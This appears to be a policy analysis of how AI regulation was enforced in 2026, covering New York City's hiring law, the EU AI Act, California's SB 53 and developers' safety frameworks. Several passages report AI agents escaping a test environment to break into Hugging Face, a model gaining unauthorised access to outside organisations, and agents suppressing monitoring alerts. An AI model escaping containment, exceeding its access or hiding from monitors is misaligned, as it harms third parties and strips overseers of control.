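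Other employers also learn little from the department's silence, less than the firms in Lukyanov's model do. Those firms know whether an inspection took place, but employers in New York don't know that or how many employers the law covers.

### Employers who stopped using the tools

Some employers changed their behaviour anyway. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that people had described giving up AI tools they had used in hiring. Paradox.ai, which sells recruitment software, said that many clients had contacted it with concerns about the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Software vendors also reacted, although the law does not cover them. Five of the 19 audit reports that researchers found within a month of the start of enforcement came from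 vendors.

These accounts are evidence that a rule can affect conduct before anyone is punished, as the GDPR did when websites dropped vendors in its first week. But there are only a few of them, mostly from a lawyer and a software company whose clients were worried enough to ask for advice. An employer that kept using an unaudited tool had no reason to tell anyone, so the accounts cannot show which response was more common.

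The city's law may have deterred some employers mainly by making discrimination suits more likely, rather than by threatening fines. An employer that gives up a tool avoids both the fine and having to publish evidence that could help someone sue it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

Dropping the tools does not necessarily make hiring fairer. Some of Schulman's clients worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates without AI, particularly in private equity and investment banking, which have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. The accounts also date from the law's first year or so, before the Comptroller showed how rarely the department found a violation. An employer that gave up a tool in 2023 for fear of a fine has since had good reason to think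 it could safely resume using it.

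## The first enforcement of the EU AI Act and American frontier-AI laws

New York City does not know how many employers its hiring law covers. Regulators of the most capable AI models have an easier start, because only a dozen or so companies build such models and everyone knows which ones. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against these companies since August. Neither law appears to have led to a fine by early December, but regulators have begun asking questions under the EU AI Act, and California has sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under older laws.

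### The AI Office's powers

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and keep documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control.

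Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to respond to a suspected violation with increasingly severe measures:

1. It can request documents and information from the provider.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when the provider's answers are not enough.
3. It can ask the provider to take measures, such as meeting a neglected duty or reducing a serious risk.
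4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office can impose a fine before it has gone through the whole list. Stan reported that it can fine a provider solely for refusing to answer a request. The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a startup with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to one and a half times its yearly revenue.

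Since 10 August, a separate regulation has set out how the Commission must run evaluations and fining proceedings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the opening and closing of a case, the provider's right to see the file and respond in writing, and time limits. The Commission must also specify the technical means and conditions for its access to a provider's model. These safeguards protect providers from arbitrary treatment, but they add work to each case, and similar steps can take a long time in the Commission's competition cases.

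The Office can start a case in several ways. It has opened separate online tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can also vote by simple majority to alert it to a dangerous model. Such an alert allows the Office to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

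### Few staff, few companies

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began. Earlier in 2026, the Commission counted 40 people working on AI safety among the Office's 140 staff, according to Agence Europe.

Whether 36 people are too few depends on how many companies they try to watch. Suppose an evaluation takes four people three months. If the unit did nothing else, it could finish 36 evaluations a year, or three for each of the twelve developers that had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk by 2026. If other work took two-thirds of its time, it could still evaluate each of them once a year. The unit could not evaluate every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, and any of the twelve might release several models in a year. But it could make an evaluation likely enough to deter the largest developers from breaking the rules, since they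 have the most to lose from a fine based on turnover.

National authorities are less prepared. The Act required every member state to name its authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had named the required single contact point. The EU has since postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Those for listed uses, such as software that sorts job applications, now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. One of these duties, which starts on 2 December 2027, requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

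The postponement is an exemption, not selective enforcement. But it removes work from national authorities that could not have done it, and for now leaves the Commission's supervision of a few large providers as the most active part of the Act's enforcement.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

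The Commission's guidelines for providers, from the same month, explain how signing the Code affects enforcement. For a signatory, the AI Office focuses on whether the company follows the Code. A provider that has not signed must explain how it meets the law by other means, and the Office warned that it may send such a provider more requests for information and for access to its models. The Office may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith, but only during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

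Signing therefore puts a provider under lighter scrutiny, much like the lenient group in Harrington's scheme. But a firm stays in that group only until an inspector finds a violation, while a provider joins the Code by signing it. Suppose the Office asked detailed questions of 80% of non-signatories and 20% of signatories each year. A provider that planned not to comply fully would then have the strongest reason to sign. The arrangement works only if the Office checks signatories often enough to catch those that break their commitments, and then moves them to closer scrutiny.

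### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules and carry systemic risk, written the necessary documentation, appointed a representative in the EU and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

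The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This makes efficient use of a small staff, since the Office would learn least from companies it already talks to. But the providers left out may be those with the best access to officials, and outsiders cannot check whether the dialogue was as thorough as a formal request.

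The requests also had a wider effect than an unannounced audit would have. A recipient knows that the Office is working, as a firm does after a clean audit in Lukyanov's model. Other providers usually learn nothing from another provider's audit, but Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests and their subjects, so every provider could see that the Office had begun its work.

### Questions after the escapes

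In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews reporting, reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the Office's requests to the most advanced developers covered, among other things, security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The panel held a special session that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the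 European Commission.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. A spokesperson said the Commission had asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to a report that Uuk summarises. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

So far the Office has used only the mildest of its powers. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves,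 and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations.

Their second point is harder to dispute than the first. Three months is a short time for a regulator to move from questions to penalties, and a badly prepared case could fail in court. But a request for information relies on a company to report on itself, and the company risks little by giving misleading answers if the Office never checks them.

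### Whether the Act covers models under test

The questions about the July incidents have a legal weakness because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before its provider places it on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this exemption puts model testing outside the Act. If they are right, the Office could not fine a developer for poor containment during tests, even when agents escape and attack other companies.

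There are also arguments against applying the exemption. It stops when a model reaches the market, and one of the models that broke out was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as Stan reported in July. OpenAI could reply that it was not testing the version it sold, since it removes some safeguards from models for testing. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That wording makes little sense if everything before release is exempt, though it could refer only to the development of models already on sale.

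The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the real world, so a court would have to decide whether an escape turns an exempt test into one that the Act covers. If the answer depends on intent, a developer with poor containment would keep an exemption that a developer openly testing on the internet would lose.

Only the courts can settle this dispute, and that could take years. Until they do, it lowers the expected penalty for violations during testing. If the Office believed it had only a 40% chance of winning on this point, a case about testing would be worth less than half as much to it as an equally serious case about a released model, and it would have reason to assign its few staff to released models instead.

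### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These companies must publish certain information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

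Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it, regardless of the attorney general's staffing or priorities.

The cap is low for the companies it covers. For a developer with revenue of exactly $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum for the same company is 3%. Unless courts count many violations, a fine of that size may persuade a developer to publish a framework, which costs little, but not to follow one that would delay a profitable model.

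### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the alleged violation could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines.

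OpenAI said it was in compliance. It called the framework's wording ambiguous but said the safeguards were required only for a model that combined high cybersecurity abilities with the capacity to work on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action on the allegation since.

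The Midas Project cannot bring the case, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the act. A case would also depend on the meaning of a framework that OpenAI wrote. If the attorney general had a 30% chance of winning and a court counted the release as one violation, the expected penalty would be at most $300,000, and the office would have to pay experts and lawyers to pursue it. A clearer framework would have made the case easier, so a developer can lower its expected penalty by writing a vague one.

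### Frameworks that change quietly

When a large developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to sending each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether readers of companies' own accounts of their framework revisions would learn what had changed. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Zhu then looked for each material change in the company's account of that revision.

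Eight of the 12 revisions came with such an account, and the other four, all from xAI, did not. The eight accounts failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. That count includes 134 changes where the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, as when a company writes that it made its safeguards less prescriptive. If those changes are counted as identified, the share falls to 30%. The table uses the stricter measure.

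| Direction of change | Material changes | Not identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Commitment added | 151 | 94 | 62% |

Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the years, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version made this optional, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

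Anthropic does better than the others at publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference, but they give no sign that it helped.

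Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Versions of Anthropic's model Claude did the first pass and the checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. The checks agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less on whether an account had announced a change fully or only hinted at it, so the 64% is less certain than the finding that most changes weaken commitments. Zhu does not infer that the companies meant to hide anything.

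What a framework omits matters as much for enforcement as how the company describes it. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the attorney general cannot enforce a commitment that the developer has removed. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Officials, journalists and groups like the Midas Project could then see what a company no longer promises without comparing two long documents line by line.

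### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. The law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to the broadcaster KQED. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency services official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. California's reporting duty therefore excludes nearly the same stage as the EU's disputed exemption, when a developer is still testing its models.

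On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

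The caption of the complaint cites two general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

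Several differences between the laws could explain why Bonta built the case on the general ones:

- **Scope.** The attack fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, while a misleading statement about safety can be deceptive whether or not anyone was hurt.
- **Evidence.** To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would need to know what happened inside the company. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside messages. A deception claim can begin with the company's public promises.
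- **Remedies.** SB 53 provides for fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.
- **Penalties.** It takes 400 violations at $2,500 to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one. But if a court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

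General laws also have drawbacks for the state. A judge will have to decide whether testing an AI model carelessly can be a public nuisance, a question legislators could have answered in advance. Even if Bonta wins, other developers may learn only that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, not what would have been enough. A breach of a specific duty, such as a missing framework, is much easier to prove and to avoid.

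Bonta also already knew OpenAI well. In 2025 he had cleared its restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model. He opened an investigation in September 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. As with Google and Meta in competition law, a company that authorities have already studied takes less work to pursue again.

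OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Courts seldom accept that argument as a defence on its own. The company says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office, though Bonta's account of the subpoenas contradicts the claim about sharing information. OpenAI is right that others have had similar incidents, since Anthropic's model also entered outside systems. But the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents over two and a half days, and its size is one possible reason for the different treatment.

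### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois, which adopted a similar law in July 2026, is the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits would give Illinois a regular check that does not depend on complaints or the attorney general's staff.

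Developers have tried to shape these laws. According to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse SB 53 and has since backed stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, while OpenAI wants states to converge on one standard. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a month after the attack on Hugging Face it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this might also help the company by hindering competitors.

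### What made regulators act

The table lists the main events of 2026 in order.

| Date | Action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI, and the attorney general announces nothing | OpenAI's release of a new model |
| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI | Press reports about the attack on Hugging Face |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests | The start of its powers on 2 August |
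| By mid-October | The AI Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Both companies' agents entering outside systems |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The attack, and a dispute over subpoenas |
| November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions | The same incidents, and reports that models are harder to monitor |

Only the August requests resembled a routine check, and even those went to selected providers. The attorneys general's letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites news reports as evidence that OpenAI had not made sure its testing environment was secure. The Midas Project's complaint concerned a duty that SB 53 specifically imposes, yet it led to no visible action in ten months, while the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report, led to a lawsuit in four months.

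The difference may reflect good judgment. A regulator with few lawyers should prefer a case about an attack on another company to one about the wording of a framework, because the attack is more serious. The facts were also easier to establish, because OpenAI had itself announced the attack on 21 July. Bonta could sue within months, while the Swedish authority needed four years to fine Spotify.

But headlines are an unreliable way to find violations. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody would have noticed. Bonta's office received the figure of more than 80 losses of control only after the attack drew its attention to OpenAI, and regulators have no comparable figure for most other developers.

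Enforcement that relies on public incidents can also discourage openness. Bonta's case draws on what OpenAI published, including its October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and a later research paper on how capable models become harder to supervise. Another developer might decide it is safer to publish less. Employees can limit this effect by reporting what a company conceals, and both California and the AI Office give them some protection or a channel for doing so. A company that hides an incident also risks a worse case against it if the incident comes out later. Neither helps much when the company has not noticed the incident.

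Requests sent to every large developer avoid part of the problem, because a company must answer them whether or not it has been in the news. The Commission's November question about how many incidents had happened would have suited such a request, but it went only to the two companies whose incidents were already public.

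## How large and small AI developers respond to sparse enforcement

The developers that regulators have publicly questioned or sued over the safety of their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are large companies. Smaller developers can see this, and a firm's size affects what it expects to lose by breaking a rule.

A large developer has more to lose from enforcement than a small one because it is easy to find and can pay a fine. But it also employs lawyers who can contest a rule or prolong a case. xAI, for example, has sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law and a California law on training data. Long cases also weaken enforcement against everyone else. If an office has ten investigators and a dispute with one large company occupies six of them for three years, only four are left to investigate all other developers during that time.

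Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If documenting a model costs €300,000, that is 3% of revenue for a developer that earns €10 million and about 0.0015% for one that earns €20 billion. Inspectors rarely visit small firms, and a firm with few assets could not pay a large fine. But small firms sometimes skip the work for reasons other than the low risk of punishment. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people at startups often saw the value of testing their models for bias but had little time for it while their company was struggling to survive.

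### Size thresholds

Legislators have responded to these differences with size thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier developers ten times higher. Its heavier duties, like those of New York's RAISE Act, also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

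Thresholds save a regulator a lot of work. If 100 companies offer models and 12 are above the threshold, an office that can do 12 reviews a year can review each of the 12 annually. Without the threshold, it would reach each company about once every eight years. Thresholds also spare small firms the fixed costs of compliance. Anthropic, which is above the threshold, welcomed SB 53's exemption for smaller companies when it published its own framework.

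Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 says that smaller systems may pose risks in future and recommends that later safety laws not rely on computing power alone. Revenue can be an even poorer guide. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing yet is below the $500 million revenue threshold, so it escapes SB 53's fines although it could easily pay them.

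Outsiders also cannot see how much computing power a company has used, or the revenue of most private companies. New York requires covered developers to register, but California does not (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). California's attorney general therefore has no official list of the companies required to produce a framework. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, because customers and outside researchers never see them. Both states' laws cover internal use, but they do not define key terms such as "extensively" or provide for independent checks.

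Size thresholds give firms near the line a reason to stay below it, and firms respond to such lines, as the exempt mergers in the United States showed. AI developers are already working out which side of the line they fall on, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to carry out a "threshold analysis". To stay below a threshold, a developer could stop a training run early, put a product in a separate company, or build on a model that somebody else trained.

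SB 53 makes two of these methods harder by counting affiliates' revenue and the computing power that went into an earlier model. The EU is more lenient about building on other firms' work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Developers can stop a training run early under either law, but the resulting weaker model would hurt a leading laboratory far more than writing a framework would. Firms that would only just cross the threshold have more reason to stop early.

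### Who publishes training-data summaries

The AI Act duty with the most detailed compliance figures has no size threshold. According to a European Commission notice, Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, based on an official template. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could fine providers for not complying. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

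In January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish summaries of training content began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They looked first at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They eventually found four, from the Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face, the Polish open project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI, as well as an unlabelled Microsoft document that resembled a summary.

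The number of published summaries then rose quickly. On 7 August, days after the AI Office's powers began, two members of the researchers' group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's later *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The share of missing summaries was about a third both times, though some summaries cover several models.

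Large developers mostly published around the date when fines became possible, rather than when the duty began. The Commission had released the template only nine days before the duty began, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements. But some small organisations with far fewer lawyers had published by January using the same template.

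Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on up to 242 points. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete and accurate the summary is, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people such as copyright owners can find and act on it. The table groups the 64 summaries graded so far by type of developer.

| Developers | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently without a summary |
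|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and nonprofit or open projects | 6 | B+ to A | C+ to A+ | 0 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | 19 | C to C+ | D+ to C | 24 |
| Other large American companies | 14 | D to B | F to B+ | 7 |
| Chinese companies | 7 | D+ to C+ | D to C | 0 |
| Other companies, mostly smaller | 18 | D to A+ | D+ to A+ | 15 |

None of the summaries from the four best-known developers earned more than a C+. The cost of paperwork cannot explain this, because these companies have more money and staff than almost anyone else on the list. Google alone accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. Grades vary much more among the smaller companies. The French startup Pleias has the highest grades of all, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is close to the bottom.

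These figures do not show that small developers comply better in general. The researchers can list a missing summary only for a model they know about, so the count would leave out an obscure startup that published nothing. Several of the small developers they did find make openness part of their purpose. A summary graded C may still be lawful, because the method treats the template's optional fields as mandatory. Some of the 46 models may not need a summary of their own. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not need one if it is only a modified version of Luna.

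In the August review, AI Accountability Lab also found that none of the summaries named the websites that providers had collected data from, although the template includes a question about them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so a publisher cannot check whether its pages were included. None of the summaries mentioned data that was the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. The AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply with the duty, according to Euractiv.

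### Saying little to avoid a larger claim

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer may rationally accept the penalty for breaking a disclosure rule if disclosure would expose it to a larger claim under copyright or privacy law.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026, but it names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general could probably act under the unfair competition law cited in the suit against OpenAI, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. An author whose books a developer used for training would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

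Suppose a full disclosure would raise a developer's chance of losing a $200 million copyright case from 5% to 15%. Disclosing would then cost it $20 million on average. At $2,500 per violation, penalties for not disclosing would reach that amount after 8,000 violations. If a court counted each day without a disclosure as one violation, that would take almost 22 years, but if it counted each user, 8,000 Californian users would be enough. The incentive to stay silent is weaker in the EU, where a 3% chance of a €600 million fine would cost a large developer nearly as much as disclosure.

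The developers that Shen and colleagues examined, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all posted AB 2013 documents, though only Anthropic tried to cover everything on the law's list. OpenAI briefly described broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. In a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, Google said that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information.

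A vague disclosure is often safer than none. It avoids most of the risk of a fine for publishing nothing, and it gives copyright owners almost no information that would help them in court. Nobody is likely to sue Google for saying that it may have used copyrighted works when it did not. Similarly, after American law required food companies to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because a company runs little risk by reporting an allergen too often.

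The pattern of grades in the EU partly supports the argument. Bria, whose 3.2 model used only licensed data, got a B+ and an A+ for its summary, while Midjourney, which film studios are suing, got a D and a D+. But developers may also want to keep their data secret from competitors, as xAI mainly argued in objecting to AB 2013, and the grades are consistent with either motive. The researchers also found no summary for Bria's newer FIBO 1.5 model, although Bria presumably has less to fear from copyright owners than most developers.

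Keeping training data secret mainly protects a developer from copyright owners who lack the evidence to start a case. Once a case begins, a court can order the developer to let the other side inspect the data, as one American court did in a case against OpenAI.

A false training-data summary is less likely to lead to a fine than a missing one. Anyone can notice a missing summary, but Shen and colleagues explain that even experts can rarely identify a model's training data by testing it, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the Commission does not plan to audit the content of summaries, though it can act on complaints.

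American food labels show what can happen when companies must disclose information but officials seldom check it. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped using random sampling to verify labels, and obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

### Early preparation and compliance on paper

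Many companies prepare for a rule before anyone can enforce it. Deng and colleagues found that employees who want more testing or documentation often cite upcoming laws to persuade managers to pay for it. This works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments, which favours large developers. In European studies, practitioners often said they first learned about such issues through the GDPR. Customers can have a similar effect. Some companies gave more support to work on explaining how models reach their results once buyers asked for it.

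Preparation does not always change how a company builds its products. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other development. In regulated fields such as finance and health care, companies often formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned people with the expertise to do it. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts policies, committees and documents that satisfy a rule without changing what it does. It suits sparse enforcement because a regulator with little time is more likely to check whether a document exists than whether anyone follows it.

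The review cannot measure how common this is among today's leading developers. Most of its studies concern older kinds of AI rather than generative models, and its coverage ends in August 2025, before SB 53 and most of the EU's new powers took effect.

The large developers' safety frameworks are more direct evidence of symbolic compliance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

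Many of the commitments they did make are hard to enforce. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. The study scored only documents, so companies may do more or less than they promise. It was also done before SB 53 took effect, so it does not show whether the law improved the frameworks.

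Zhu found signs that companies do not always keep a clear record of these documents. Developers changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label, and two of those changes were material. Anthropic lists the changes across four versions of its SB 53 compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list. Zhu also notes that companies announce strengthened commitments more readily than weakened ones, and that this fits a theory from the sociology of organisations in which companies display rules to outsiders and run their work separately.

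Without a register, nobody can calculate what share of the developers covered by SB 53 has published the required framework. Even a high share would be weak evidence of deterrence, because a company that already had a safety framework could comply by publishing a new version of it, whether or not it feared the attorney general. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state bills on frontier AI had failed, while the ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53's approach as very light-touch. A better test of the law would be whether a developer delays a profitable release because its framework requires a safeguard that is not ready.

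### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A regulator may also know that a developer is breaking a rule but be unable to enforce it, as European authorities found with Clearview AI. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that only a few jurisdictions are powerful enough to enforce their digital rules abroad. They advise the others to concentrate on local companies that build products on foreign models. Those companies have local assets, and competitors who follow the rules have a reason to complain about those who don't. They also suggest that smaller countries work together on international technical standards to influence the developers themselves.

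Holding a local company responsible works for harms it can prevent, such as unfair rejections by a hiring tool. But a local company cannot tell what data a foreign developer used or rerun the safety tests the developer skipped. Holding it responsible for those failures would mainly discourage it from using the model.

Training-data summaries suggest that the EU is one of the jurisdictions with some influence over foreign developers. By early August 2026, the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs. None has paid a fine, so they may have acted to protect their access to European customers. Their summaries mostly received grades as low as those of the large American companies. Moonshot and Alibaba, which the researchers also discussed in August, are on neither the list of published summaries nor the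 list of missing ones, so the lists do not show whether they complied.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them. If the AI Office ordered a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, the developer could switch it off. If the model were open-weight, hosting platforms could remove their copies, but thousands of companies and individuals might keep theirs. Losing access to the European market is also a weaker threat to a publisher that gives its model away and earns nothing there.

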